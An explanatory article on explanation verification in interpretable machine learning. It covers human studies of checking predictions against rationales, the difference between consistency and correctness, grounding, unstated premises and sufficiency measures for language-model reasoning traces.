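# Explanation verification: checking a model's prediction against its input and a stated rationale

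## The task and where it came from

In explanation verification, researchers test how well people can use the reasons that come with a machine-learning model's output. The person sees the *input* (the case given to the model, such as a patient's symptoms), the *prediction* (the model's output for that case) and a *rationale* (the reasons shown for the prediction, whether or not they caused it). They must then decide whether the prediction is consistent with the input and the rationale. When the input is a question, as it often is with the language models behind chatbots, the prediction is the model's answer.

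Suppose a shop's recommendation system picks a tent for a customer. The input is that the customer will travel on foot in autumn. The rationale is that the customer prefers a tent under two kilograms for walking trips and a waterproof one in autumn. The prediction is a tent that the catalogue lists as waterproof and weighing three kilograms. A salesperson who checks the prediction against the input and the rationale will reject the tent because it is heavier than the customer wants for a walking trip. The salesperson doesn't need to know whether the tent is any good or how the system picked it.

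Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), from Harvard University and Google Brain, defined the task in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, using the example of a salesperson checking a product against a consumer's preferences. A person sees an input, an explanation and an output, and must answer the question "is the output consistent with the input and the supposed rationale?" The rationale was only "supposed" because the group wrote the explanations by hand to resemble what a machine might generate, without using a model. Researchers had proposed many kinds of explanation and had mostly defended them by face validity, meaning that they looked understandable. A decision tree with five nodes is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but the literature offered little guidance on where the limits of human reasoning lay, or on which sorts of complexity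 made explanations hardest to follow. The group therefore timed people doing the verification task while varying the length and intricacy of the rationales.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic tasks

An explanation is good or bad for some purpose, so Narayanan and colleagues began by sorting the purposes. *Intrinsic* tasks rely on the explanation alone. They include verification, as well as counterfactual reasoning, in which a person works out what changes to the input would produce a different output. *Extrinsic* tasks also rely on other facts about the environment. Two examples are safety, which is about whether the explanation helps a user notice when the system is about to make a mistake, and trust, which is about whether it raises the user's confidence in the system.

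Narayanan and colleagues conceded that extrinsic tasks are "ultimately what we care about", but these tasks are hard to study. Testing safety requires ensuring that all participants have similar knowledge and assumptions about the world. Testing trust requires separating what people know from what they think they know, and it may be possible to raise or lower their trust at will without changing the accuracy of the predictions. Verification avoids both difficulties. The group calls it the simplest intrinsic setting, and they valued the simplicity partly because it left them room to work out the experimental design. They excluded explanations meant to persuade.

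An intrinsic task requires some facts about the world, so "relying on the explanation alone" slightly overstates the case. The salesperson needs a catalogue to check the tent, and someone who checks a recommendation of bagels against a rule about grains has to know that bagels are grains. The experimenter supplies these facts, and every participant gets the same ones. The 2018 experiments used an on-screen dictionary for this, and made the customers and patients aliens so that no participant could know anything about their tastes or illnesses beforehand.

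### Rationales and decision sets

A rationale can take many forms. The 2018 paper lists decision trees, exemplars, several kinds of rules, and sensitivity analyses that show which parts of an input affect the output. The most common form in user studies has been feature importance, often shown as a set of highlighted words or a ranking of the factors that influenced the prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulates 29 experimental settings, of which 18 used feature importance and another seven used rationales in prose. A newer form is the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer.

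These forms differ in how much information they give a checker. A rule states what should follow from a case, but highlighted words indicate only that those words mattered, so a person checking whether "negative review" follows from them has to supply the rule.

Narayanan and colleagues used *decision sets*, which are lists of if-then rules, any of which may apply to a case. The attraction was that a reader can scan for the rule that fits and read off its output. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, give the formal definition. A rule is a pair (*s*, *c*), in which *s* is a conjunction of conditions, such as "smoker, with a respiratory illness, aged 50 or over", and *c* is a class label, such as "lung cancer". A decision set is a set of these pairs, and it assigns labels as follows:

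- If a case satisfies exactly one *s*, it receives the matching *c*.
- If it satisfies none, it receives a default label.
- If it satisfies more than one, a tie-breaking function chooses the label.

The order of the rules makes no difference. In a decision list, by contrast, "else" links each rule to the ones above it, so a reader who wants to apply the third rule must first check that the first two do not apply.

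A person who sees only the rules cannot verify a prediction that depends on the default label or the tie-breaker. Across the datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues tried, between 14 and 22 percent of cases depended on one or the other. *No silver bullet* (2023) points out that when two rules with different labels fit the same case and nothing breaks the tie, the decision set does not define a classification function. An experimenter therefore has to choose cases for which the visible rules determine a single label.

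The decision sets in the alien experiments were looser than this definition. Two lines from an example in the 2018 paper, with brackets added, show how:

> weekend and raining → sad
>
> sad → (vegetables and candy) or spices

On a rainy weekend this alien is sad, and when sad it wants either spices or vegetables with candy. Recommending spices is therefore consistent with the rationale, but recommending vegetables alone is not. The output side of a rule can list alternatives, and one line can use the result of another, unlike in Lakkaraju and colleagues' rules, which are self-contained. "Sad" is what the later literature calls a *cognitive chunk*, a combination of conditions that the reader has to handle as one new concept.

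Two years before the task had its name, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked people something close to a verification question. They showed 47 students in a data-mining course at Stanford either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from medical data, and asked true-or-false questions, such as whether a patient who has a respiratory illness and smokes is certain to have lung cancer. Under the rule quoted above, the answer is no, because the question leaves out the patient's age. Students with a decision set got 97 percent of such questions right and took about 28 seconds per question, compared with 82 percent and about 36 seconds for students with a decision list. As in verification, the students tested a proposed output against written rules, but they had only part of the input and had to judge whether it guaranteed the conclusion.

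### The debt to Doshi-Velez and Kim

Later papers trace the task further back, to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed three levels for evaluating interpretability. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real job. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanation, and the researcher checks whether the diagnoses improve. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so that lay participants can stand in for scarce and expensive experts. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal property, such as a model's sparsity, as a proxy for interpretability, without involving people. It makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

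Verification belongs to the middle level. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and the participants needed no medical knowledge. The study's purpose also fits the scheme, since the researchers hoped to tell designers which formal properties of an explanation are worth optimising.

It is unclear whether Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper contains the task itself. Lage, Chen and colleagues, from the same research group, describe simulation, verification and a counterfactual task as "three canonical tasks suggested in" that paper in their 2018 conference paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In a longer 2019 version with the same title, they again present their three tasks as following Doshi-Velez and Kim's suggestion. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, find two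 relevant tasks in the 2017 paper, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, both of which test whether a person can predict a model's behaviour.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's text supports Hase and Bansal's account. It gives three examples of human-grounded experiments, none of which is verification. In a binary forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and must produce the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and must say what would have to change for the model to reach a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim do use the verb in their introduction, where they write that a system's explanation would let us "verify whether that reasoning is sound" by standards such as safety and non-discrimination, but this is a much larger task than checking a tent against a list of preferences.

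The closest example to verification in Doshi-Velez and Kim's list is the intrusion test, in which people have to tell a model's true output from a corrupted one. The test comes from research on topic models (programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of texts into themes). It is similar to accepting or rejecting a prediction, but Doshi-Velez and Kim class it as a form of forward simulation. They offered their list only as examples of potential experiments, so verification could reasonably be added to it. They evidently had no objection to this, since both co-authored the papers by Lage and colleagues. It is fair to credit Doshi-Velez and Kim with the scheme, and to credit Narayanan and colleagues, whose paper does not attribute the task to anyone else, with defining and naming the task.

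### Two senses of "verification"

The name "explanation verification" has caused trouble because researchers use it for two different judgments. One is a *consistency check*, which determines whether the prediction follows from applying the rationale to the input. The other is a *correctness check*, which determines whether the prediction is true.

An answer can be consistent with its rationale without being correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" and give the rationale that a country's capital is its largest city and that Sydney is Australia's largest. This answer follows from the rationale but is wrong. If the model had answered "Canberra" with the same rationale, the answer would have been correct but inconsistent with the rationale.

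Narayanan and colleagues (2018) and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) both use "verification" to mean the consistency check, although their wording differs. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the 2019 paper, has participants verify whether the system's prediction "is consistent with a recommended prediction". The scenario is a user who already expects a certain output and wants to know whether the system agrees. The participant's work is nearly the same in both versions, which is to apply the rules to the input and compare the result with what is on the screen. A mismatch in the 2018 version counts against the system, because its prediction doesn't match its own rationale, while in the 2019 version it may only mean that the user expected something else.

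Even in the 2018 study, participants were not asked directly about consistency. They had to say whether the recommended ingredients were a good choice or, in the medical version, whether the drugs were appropriate. Taken literally, those questions are about correctness. The wording caused no problem because the aliens were invented, so the rules on the screen were the only standard for a good meal or an appropriate drug. Checking consistency and checking correctness therefore had to give the same result, though the results could differ with real patients.

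Fok and Weld use the other sense, in which verifying a candidate answer means determining whether it is correct. They base a theory of when explanations help people make decisions on that definition. Most recent work with language models uses the word the same way. The instructions in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tell participants that they will verify whether proposed answers to maths problems are correct, sometimes with the model's explanation and sometimes without. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses "fact-verification" for rating the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Other studies ask for the same kind of judgment without relying on the word. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people marked details that a model had extracted from science news articles as correct or incorrect, and on average 30 percent of the details were incorrect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered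 by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged eight answers from an AI system, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment.

How a study scores responses is a better guide to which sense it uses than its vocabulary is. The 25 cents depended on whether the AI's answer was right. Narayanan and colleagues instead scored participants on whether they correctly identified an output as consistent or inconsistent with the rules, regardless of whether the output was true.

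Both checks also differ from *faithfulness*, which is whether the rationale describes what produced the model's prediction. The word "consistent" can mislead here too, because *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that is consistent with the model's decision process. This consistency is between the rationale and the model's inner workings, which the person doing a verification task never sees. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), urged researchers to keep faithfulness separate from the other qualities they want in an explanation. The experimenters in the alien studies could ignore the issue because they had written the rules and stipulated that the system followed them. The shop can't ignore it, because if its system picks tents to clear overstock and attaches a list of the customer's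 preferences afterwards, a light, waterproof tent will still pass the salesperson's check.

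## What has to be compared before accepting or rejecting

The salesperson who rejected the tent compared the customer's plans with the preferences, to see which preferences applied, and then compared those preferences with the tent. Other rationales call for more work than this. Depending on the case, a checker may have to establish that:

- The rationale fits the input. With a rule, the case has to meet the rule's conditions. With prose, any claim in the rationale about the case has to be true of the case. The name for this is *grounding*, though some papers call it factuality.
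- The prediction follows from the rationale.
- Any unstated premises behind that step are acceptable.
- The rationale doesn't leave out something in the input that counts against the prediction. If the customer is travelling with two children, a light, waterproof tent for one person matches both preferences but is still a bad choice.

### The alien example, step by step

The sad alien's preferences include a rule about gas, which makes them harder to check than they look. As before, the alien is sad on a rainy weekend and then wants either spices or vegetables with candy. The remaining line of the example from Narayanan and colleagues is:

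> "spinach or chocolate → gas (which the alien hates)"

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the system recommends carrots and lemon drops. The dictionary lists carrots and spinach as vegetables, and lemon drops as a candy without chocolate. The table shows the look-ups for this meal and for the same meal with spinach instead of carrots.

| Look-up | Carrots and lemon drops | Spinach and lemon drops |
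|---|---|---|
| Input: is it a weekend, and is it raining? | Yes, so the alien is sad | Yes, so the alien is sad |
| Rule for a sad alien: what does it want? | Vegetables and candy, or else spices | Vegetables and candy, or else spices |
| Dictionary: does the meal contain a vegetable and a candy? | Yes | Yes |
| Rule about gas: does the meal contain spinach or chocolate? | No | Yes, spinach |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject, because the alien would get gas |

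Both meals satisfy the rule for a sad alien. A person who stops after reading that rule's output will wrongly accept the spinach. The supposed advantage of decision sets is that readers can scan for the rule that fits, but here that works only if they keep scanning after finding one.

The rule about gas also works differently from the others. Its left side lists foods, so the checker has to compare it with the recommendation rather than the weather. Its right side is a consequence, so the rule doesn't forbid anything. To reject a recommendation because it causes gas, the checker also needs the premise that a good meal avoids what the alien hates. No rule states this premise, though the remark in brackets makes it obvious.

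Sometimes the participant has to translate the input before any rule about food applies. On one screen from the 2018 study, it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. One line of the rules defines "checking the news or coughing" as "windy", and the last line gives fruit and grains for a windy weekend. The participant has to work out that coughing counts as windy, apply the last line, and then use the dictionary to check whether the recommended ingredients are fruit and grains. Intermediate concepts like this slowed people down.

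Lage and colleagues designed their 2019 experiments to block shortcuts. Every question included three observations about the alien, and participants needed all three to reach the right verdict. Each recommended item also matched half of the lines in the decision set, so participants could not judge the recommendation just by finding the item in the rules.

The alien studies required people only to match the rules' conditions to the input and work out whether the recommendation followed. The rules were general statements about what the alien wanted in given circumstances, so they could not misdescribe the day in question. The dictionary supplied unstated facts, and because the aliens were invented, people had no outside considerations to weigh.

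### Grounding and consistency in prose

A rationale in prose usually contains claims about the particular case, and these can be false. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, scored explanations written by language models on two properties. *Factuality*, their word for grounding, means that the explanation agrees with the text the model was given. *Consistency* means that the explanation entails the prediction, as a human reader would judge it.

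One of their questions was "Who calls a governor?" According to the accompanying passage, Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor, and Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician. The model answered "Tiffany", on the grounds that Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas. The checker's look-ups go as follows:

1. The passage does contain "Tiffany calls Nicholas".
2. It does not contain "Nicholas is a governor", because Nicholas is a musician. The rationale fails on grounding.
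3. If both claims were true, Tiffany would be someone who calls a governor. The answer is consistent with the rationale.

Another question produced the opposite failure. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly reported from the passage that Atzerodt was born in June 1835 and Johnson in December 1808. It then answered "George Atzerodt". Both dates pass the grounding check, but they show that Johnson was older.

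The governor question comes from a synthetic dataset in which every question and explanation follows a template, and this let Ye and Durrett define both properties exactly. A question has the form "Who *V* *P*?", where *V* is a verb and *P* a profession. An explanation has the form "*N₁* is *P′* and *N₂* *V′* *N₃*", and the answer is a name, *N₄*. The explanation is consistent if and only if:

- *P′* = *P* and *V′* = *V*, so that it addresses the question; and
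- *N₁* = *N₃* and *N₂* = *N₄*, so that its two halves join up and lead to the answer.

An explanation is factual if and only if the passage contains both "*N₁* is *P′*" and "*N₂* *V′* *N₃*" word for word. This test doesn't use the question or the answer, and the consistency test doesn't use the passage. In this dataset, an explanation that passes both tests must end in the right answer, because each passage contains exactly one person who fits the question. Passing only one test doesn't guarantee the right answer.

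*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using explicit tests like this wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, rather than judging whether the reasoning sounds plausible. Most prose has no template to test against, so Ye and Durrett had to read and label the explanations by hand for their two datasets of natural text.

### Why consistency alone lets so much through

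Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT answer 250 of the synthetic questions and then explain each answer. The explanations were consistent in 95.2 percent of cases (238) but factual in only 51.6 percent (129). Even if every factual explanation was also consistent, at least 109 consistent explanations relied on a false statement. A checker who asked only whether the answer followed from the explanation would have accepted all 238 consistent explanations, at least 109 of which (about 46 percent) were ungrounded.

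This is not very surprising, because once a model's answer is "Tiffany", it is easy to write two sentences that lead to Tiffany if they don't have to match the passage. A rationale can always be made consistent with the answer by assuming whatever the answer needs. The extreme case is a rationale that repeats the answer. In another of Ye and Durrett's datasets, a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another. Given a sentence about two construction workers talking in a truck, the model judged "Two people are outside a truck" to be true, "because two people are outside a truck".

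The gap between the percentages matters more than their exact values, which depended heavily on the prompt. When InstructGPT explained before answering, consistency fell to 64.8 percent and factuality rose to 72.8 percent. When Ye and Durrett then reversed the order of the two sentences in the sample explanations, consistency rose to 97.6 percent and factuality fell to 53.6 percent. A stronger model, text-davinci-002, reached 91.6 percent factuality when it explained first. These models are now several generations old.

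More recent studies have measured consistency by removing the answer and checking which answer the remaining text supports. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, did this with about 66,000 reasoning traces from six Llama and Qwen models answering multiple-choice questions in six languages. An evaluator read each trace without its answer and picked the option that the reasoning supported, or marked it "inconclusive". The evaluator's choice differed from the model's answer in 0.9 to 3.1 percent of cases in English and 8.5 to 13.3 percent in Korean, depending on the model. Mismatches were more common when the model's answer was wrong, at 3.4 to 12.9 percent in English and 18 to 28 percent in Korean.

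The English figures suggest that reasoning traces now rarely contradict their answers, but the measurement is rough. The evaluator, a language model, agreed with the human consensus on only 62.5 percent of the 24 validation items, so it can't reliably distinguish a rate of one percent from a rate of three. The researchers also machine-translated the non-English traces into English before evaluation, which may have added some of the mismatch in Korean. None of the six models is close to the best available today.

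The errors in these traces fit the older pattern. Unsupported claims and ambiguous facts accounted for 23 and 24 percent of the errors that Ovalle and colleagues' evaluator detected, compared with 18 percent for illogical leaps. They conclude that models seem to have more trouble grounding their reasoning in verifiable information than avoiding contradictions. Much of the checker's work is therefore now comparing the rationale with the input, which was trivial in the alien studies.

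*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses the same method on reasoning that is supposed to end in a wrong answer. The traces imitate a student's faulty solution to a maths problem. A model sees the trace without its final answer and is told to continue the reasoning without correcting it. The trace counts as consistent if the model reaches the student's wrong answer, and as inconsistent if the model repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer.

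Human checkers may be tempted to make the same repair. In a consistency check, someone who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra may wrongly reject "Sydney" even though it follows from the rationale about largest cities.

A longer trace requires more comparisons, because each step has to agree with the input and follow from the steps before it. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call these requirements groundedness and validity, and show how the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965 can fail either one. The claim is ungrounded if the input gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if the earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

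Judging groundedness and judging validity also seem to require different abilities, at least from machines. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for automatic evaluators on a benchmark of common-sense reasoning and found that scores on the two tasks were only weakly correlated. One evaluator did well on groundedness but trailed the others by more than ten percentage points on validity.

### Unstated premises

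Even the simplest prose rationale leaves out some premise. To see that the birth dates support the answer "Johnson", a reader has to supply the premise that the person born earlier is older. That premise is uncontroversial, but the checker needs a policy on which premises it will supply and which the rationale must state.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to infer a model's answers from its explanations, treating the task as logical entailment. People were told to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only for what was missing. Under this rule, "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a "yes" to the question of whether pigs can use chopsticks. The reader supplies the fact that pigs are omnivores and accepts the absurd claim about chopsticks because it is part of the explanation. "Omnivores can eat meat"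 entails no answer to the question.

The policy is sensible, and a verification study could adopt it directly, but annotators using it still disagreed. Three annotators judged each item. Their agreement was moderate on questions of fact (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and only fair (0.27) on predictions about which of two replies a reader would prefer. People evidently differ over how much they may add to a rationale before the conclusion no longer comes from it.

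The alternative is to write down the missing premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning traces. A language model translates each step into a formula of first-order logic, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) checks whether the earlier statements entail it. If they don't, the language model proposes a premise from the source text or from common sense, and the solver checks again.

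In one example, a boy named Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. According to a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. The reasoning trace includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" and ends with the conclusion that he qualifies that year. The birth year alone doesn't entail this step, so the system checking the trace adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 minus 2005 is 18, the step then follows. The system labels a step "ungrounded" if it can't find an adequate premise, and a "contradiction" if the earlier statements imply the opposite.

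Even the people who designed the system can get these premises wrong. Feng and colleagues write that the premise about ages would contradict the step "Charlie is at most 15" if the trace had contained it. But the premise sets only an upper limit. "At most 18" and "at most 15" can both be true, so the false step would be unsupported but not contradicted. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

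With added premises, 45 percent of traces passed on a set of logic puzzles, 25 percent on biomedical questions and 15 percent on questions of tax law. A variant labelled "NoPrem", apparently the same system without the step that proposes premises, passed only 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 percent, so hardly any trace was a complete argument as written. The model answered 76 to 81 percent of the questions correctly, and the system also fails any trace it can't translate into logic, so the low pass rates don't mean that most of the reasoning was bad.

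Even when a trace passes, someone still has to check whether its premises are true. Feng and colleagues point out that the system could list a false premise, such as "the sky is purple," as one the argument needs. They had another language model judge the common-sense premises, and it found between 84 and 93 percent of them acceptable. A human checker who receives the list doesn't have to find the hidden premises but still has to judge them.

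There is no agreement on how much a rationale may leave unstated. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the step "a part of something is present in that something", which the annotators of one dataset marked as necessary and the annotators of another marked as unnecessary. A study that asks people whether an answer "follows" without specifying how much may be left unstated partly measures their tolerance for missing steps.

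### Evidence the rationale leaves out

A rationale can be grounded and lead to the prediction even when something else in the input should have changed the outcome. This happens because most everyday rationales support a prediction without proving it. No further fact can undo a conclusion that true premises entail, but a preference for light tents is only one consideration, and the two children may outweigh it.

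The salesperson can catch the one-person tent, since the children are part of the input. But to do so, the salesperson has to look past the rationale and ask what else matters to someone buying a tent, which takes knowledge the salesperson was not supposed to need. Strictly, the tent passes a consistency check, because it follows from applying the preferences to the customer's plans. The objection to it belongs to a correctness check. Narayanan and colleagues leave some room for the other reading, because they ask whether the output is consistent with the input as well as with the rationale, and one could fairly call a one-person tent inconsistent with three travellers. Where rationales may be selective, an experimenter has to tell participants which reading to use.

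Missing rules are harder to notice than missing facts. If the screen had left out the rule about gas, the spinach and lemon drops would have passed every look-up. The participant could not have known that a rule was missing, because the screen showed the input but not the alien's full preferences.

Omissions of this kind affect how well people understand a system. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Todd Kulesza and others varied whether a recommendation system's explanations were sound ("nothing but the truth") and complete ("the whole truth"). They found that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. Someone only verifying a single recommendation can reach a verdict without an accurate picture, and may not realise that their picture is incomplete.

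### Whether the rationale contains enough

A rationale is *sufficient* if it contains everything needed to reach the prediction. If the rationale is insufficient, the prediction doesn't contradict it but doesn't follow from it either. Ovalle and colleagues gave their evaluator the option "inconclusive" for such cases. A participant who can only accept or reject has to guess which answer the experimenter wants.

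In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a way to score sufficiency in reasoning traces. They wanted to know whether a person reading a model's trace could spot bad reasoning in it. A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 on two scales. *Legibility* is whether a person can read and follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the trace contains every non-trivial step the user would need to reach the output.

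The instructions to the rating model include several traces for one problem, which is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

- A trace that cites Pythagoras's theorem and works through √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5 scores 4 on both scales.
- The same working without any mention of the theorem scores 3 for coverage.
- "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 comes from.
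- The full argument in German, in response to a question in English, scores 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

Coverage depends on the reader, since a step that is trivial for a mathematician may not be for a schoolchild. Emmons and colleagues therefore assume a reader with the same expertise as the person who asked the question. They acknowledge that the score also depends on which steps the rating model classifies as trivial.

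Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 95 to 99 percent of the maximum score for coverage and 97 to 100 percent for legibility. These high scores apply only to correct answers on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues excluded easy problems because a model may not need its trace to solve them, and wrong answers because a confused model tends to write a confused trace. Both exclusions suit the study's purpose, but they remove the cases that matter most for verification, which is meant to catch wrong answers.

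Coverage is also different from consistency, because a trace can contain all the reasoning needed for the correct answer and material that contradicts it, and still receive full marks. In some Gemini 2.5 Flash traces identified by the rating model, the reasoning supported one solution before the model returned another, and the scoring rules don't penalise this contradiction in itself. A trace in which the model says it guessed on a multiple-choice question also scores 4, because nothing is concealed, but it gives a person verifying the answer no grounds for accepting it over the others.

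A more direct test of sufficiency is to hand the rationale to someone else and see whether they can use it. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, has a model write its reasoning as a series of operations, leaving out the intermediate values and the final answer. A second model, with the help of calculators and other tools, then carries out the operations without seeing the original problem. Yang reports what share of the first model's correct answers the second model recovers. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, and averaged over four ways of prompting for the reasoning, the results were:

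| Type of question | Correct answers recovered |
|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 98.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 95.4% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 94.9% |
| Knowledge across many subjects (MMLU) | 85.8% |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 68.2% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 38.5% |

Yang attributes the low figure for HotpotQA to its dependence on outside facts that the model has to retrieve, which a list of operations can't contain. On the puzzles, the prompt had a large effect that the average doesn't show. The second model recovered 95.8 percent of the first model's correct answers when the first model reasoned step by step, but 45.7 percent when it drew up a plan and then followed it. So whether a model that solves a problem also produces a sufficient rationale can depend on the prompt.

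Yang calls an explanation trustworthy if the second model recovers the *correct* answer from it, which tests consistency and correctness together. The argument for Sydney would fail this test even if the second model followed it and answered Sydney. A test of consistency alone would compare the second model's answer with the first model's, right or wrong, as *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* does.

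Another approach measures how much easier the answer is to predict with the rationale than without it. Lee and Hockenmaier give the formula

> −log *g′*(*a* | *q*) + log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*)

where *g′* is the probability that one model assigns to answer *a* given only the question *q*, and *g* is the probability that another assigns when it also has the text *t*. If the text raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The measure is convenient because it needs no human judges, but it is no substitute for checking whether the answer follows. "The answer is B" makes B very easy to predict and gives no reason for it.

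### Why highlights don't state a rule

Highlighted words are poorly suited to the verification task. Suppose a program classifies the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" as negative, and highlights "dull" and "superb". The highlights are necessarily grounded, because they are part of the input, but they don't lead to a prediction. The program could have highlighted the same two words if it had classified the review as positive, and the rationale would have looked just as good. In the alien example, by contrast, swapping carrots for spinach was enough to change the verdict.

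The premises about birth dates and ages filled only a small gap in the reasoning, but here the checker has to supply all of it, with a rule such as "a dull plot outweighs superb acting." Most people will probably just ask themselves whether the review sounds negative. That tests whether the prediction is correct, and they could have tested that without the highlights.

Numbers help if they come with a rule for combining them. Suppose the program gives "dull" a weight of −0.6 and "superb" a weight of +0.4, and classifies a review as negative when the total is below zero. For a review containing both words, these weights add up to −0.2, so a checker would be right to reject "positive". But the display has to include everything that goes into the total. If the program starts every review at +0.3, the total is +0.1 and the prediction should be "positive", so a checker shown only the two most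 important words and their weights would reach the wrong verdict.

Yang makes a similar criticism of methods that find the influential parts of an input by changing them and observing the effect on the output. These methods identify each part in isolation and don't show how the reasoning fits together, so they don't give a second model or a person any reasoning to carry out.

One advantage of highlights over prose is that they keep the rest of the input in view. If a review contains "not dull" and the program highlights only "dull", the reader can see the "not" beside it. If a prose rationale mentioned only "dull", the reader would have to go back to the review to notice the omission.

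## How verification differs from simulation, counterfactual and justification tasks

Besides verification, researchers use rationales in forward simulation (predicting the model's output), counterfactual tasks (reasoning about a changed input) and justification tasks (giving or rating reasons why a prediction is a good one). A rationale can work well for one of these tasks and badly for another, so a result from one may not apply to the others.

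### The tasks as functions

Let *x* be the input, *y* the prediction on the screen and *f*(*x*) the model's real output, which equals *y* unless the experimenter has swapped in a different prediction. Let *r* be a rationale made of rules, and *r*(*x*) the set of outputs it permits for *x*. For the sad alien, *r*(*x*) contains carrots with lemon drops but not spinach with lemon drops. Let *x′* be a changed version of the input.

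| Task | Person sees | Person returns | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | *x*, *r*, *y* | Yes or no | "Yes" if *y* is in *r*(*x*), otherwise "no" |
| Forward simulation | *x*, *r* | A prediction | Any output in *r*(*x*), or else *f*(*x*) |
| Counterfactual: does the verdict on *y* change? | *x*, *r*, *y*, *x′* | Yes or no | "Yes" if *y* is in just one of *r*(*x*) and *r*(*x′*) |
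| Counterfactual: what is the new output? | *x*, *r*, *y*, *x′* | A prediction | *f*(*x′*) |
| Counterfactual: what change would alter the output? | *x*, *r*, *y* | A changed input *x′* | Any *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*) |
| Justification: how good are the reasons? | *x*, *r*, *y* | A rating | None |

The correct response in verification depends only on the rationale, so a participant can get every item right without learning anything about *f*. Forward simulation can be scored against either the rationale or the model itself. Lage and colleagues had no real model behind their rules, so they counted any output the rules permitted as correct. Hase and Bansal compared people's predictions with the outputs of real models. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) allows for both standards, because a person's prediction can match the AI or the simpler model that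 explains it. The two standards give the same result when the rationale permits a single output and describes the model accurately.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes the *model decision boundary*, which divides inputs by the label the model gives them, from the *task decision boundary*, which divides them by their true label. Forward simulation measures how well people understand the model decision boundary, while a correctness check measures how well they understand the task decision boundary.

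These standards can give three different results. Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney because a country's capital is its largest city, and someone then asks it for the capital of Turkey. The rationale implies Istanbul, but the correct answer is Ankara. The model might say either, and if it says Ankara, it isn't using the rule it gave for Australia.

### Simulating first and then comparing

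One way to verify a prediction is to work out which output the rationale implies for the input and compare it with the model's prediction. If the rationale permits only one output, verification is simulation plus a comparison. Lage and colleagues suggest that their participants worked this way, because verification took them longer than simulation.

Simulating an output and comparing it with the model's prediction can fail as a way to verify the prediction when the rationale permits several outputs. Simulation requires finding any one member of *r*(*x*), the set of permitted outputs, while verification requires testing whether a particular output is in that set. Suppose a rule gives a calm alien "spices or vegetables". In a simulation task, the participant can choose spices and stop reading. In a verification task where the system recommends carrots, the participant has to read on to "vegetables"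 and find carrots in the dictionary. Someone who simulates, gets "spices" and compares it with carrots will reject a recommendation that the rule allows.

Rules in the 2019 study had outputs such as "spices or vegetables and grains", and a simulation counted as correct if the participant ticked any permitted combination. Another explanation for the timing result, then, is that verification may have been slower because people had to read more of the rule, whether or not they simulated first. Errors could help to separate the two explanations. People who simulate one output and stop should wrongly reject recommendations that match a later alternative more often than ones that match the first.

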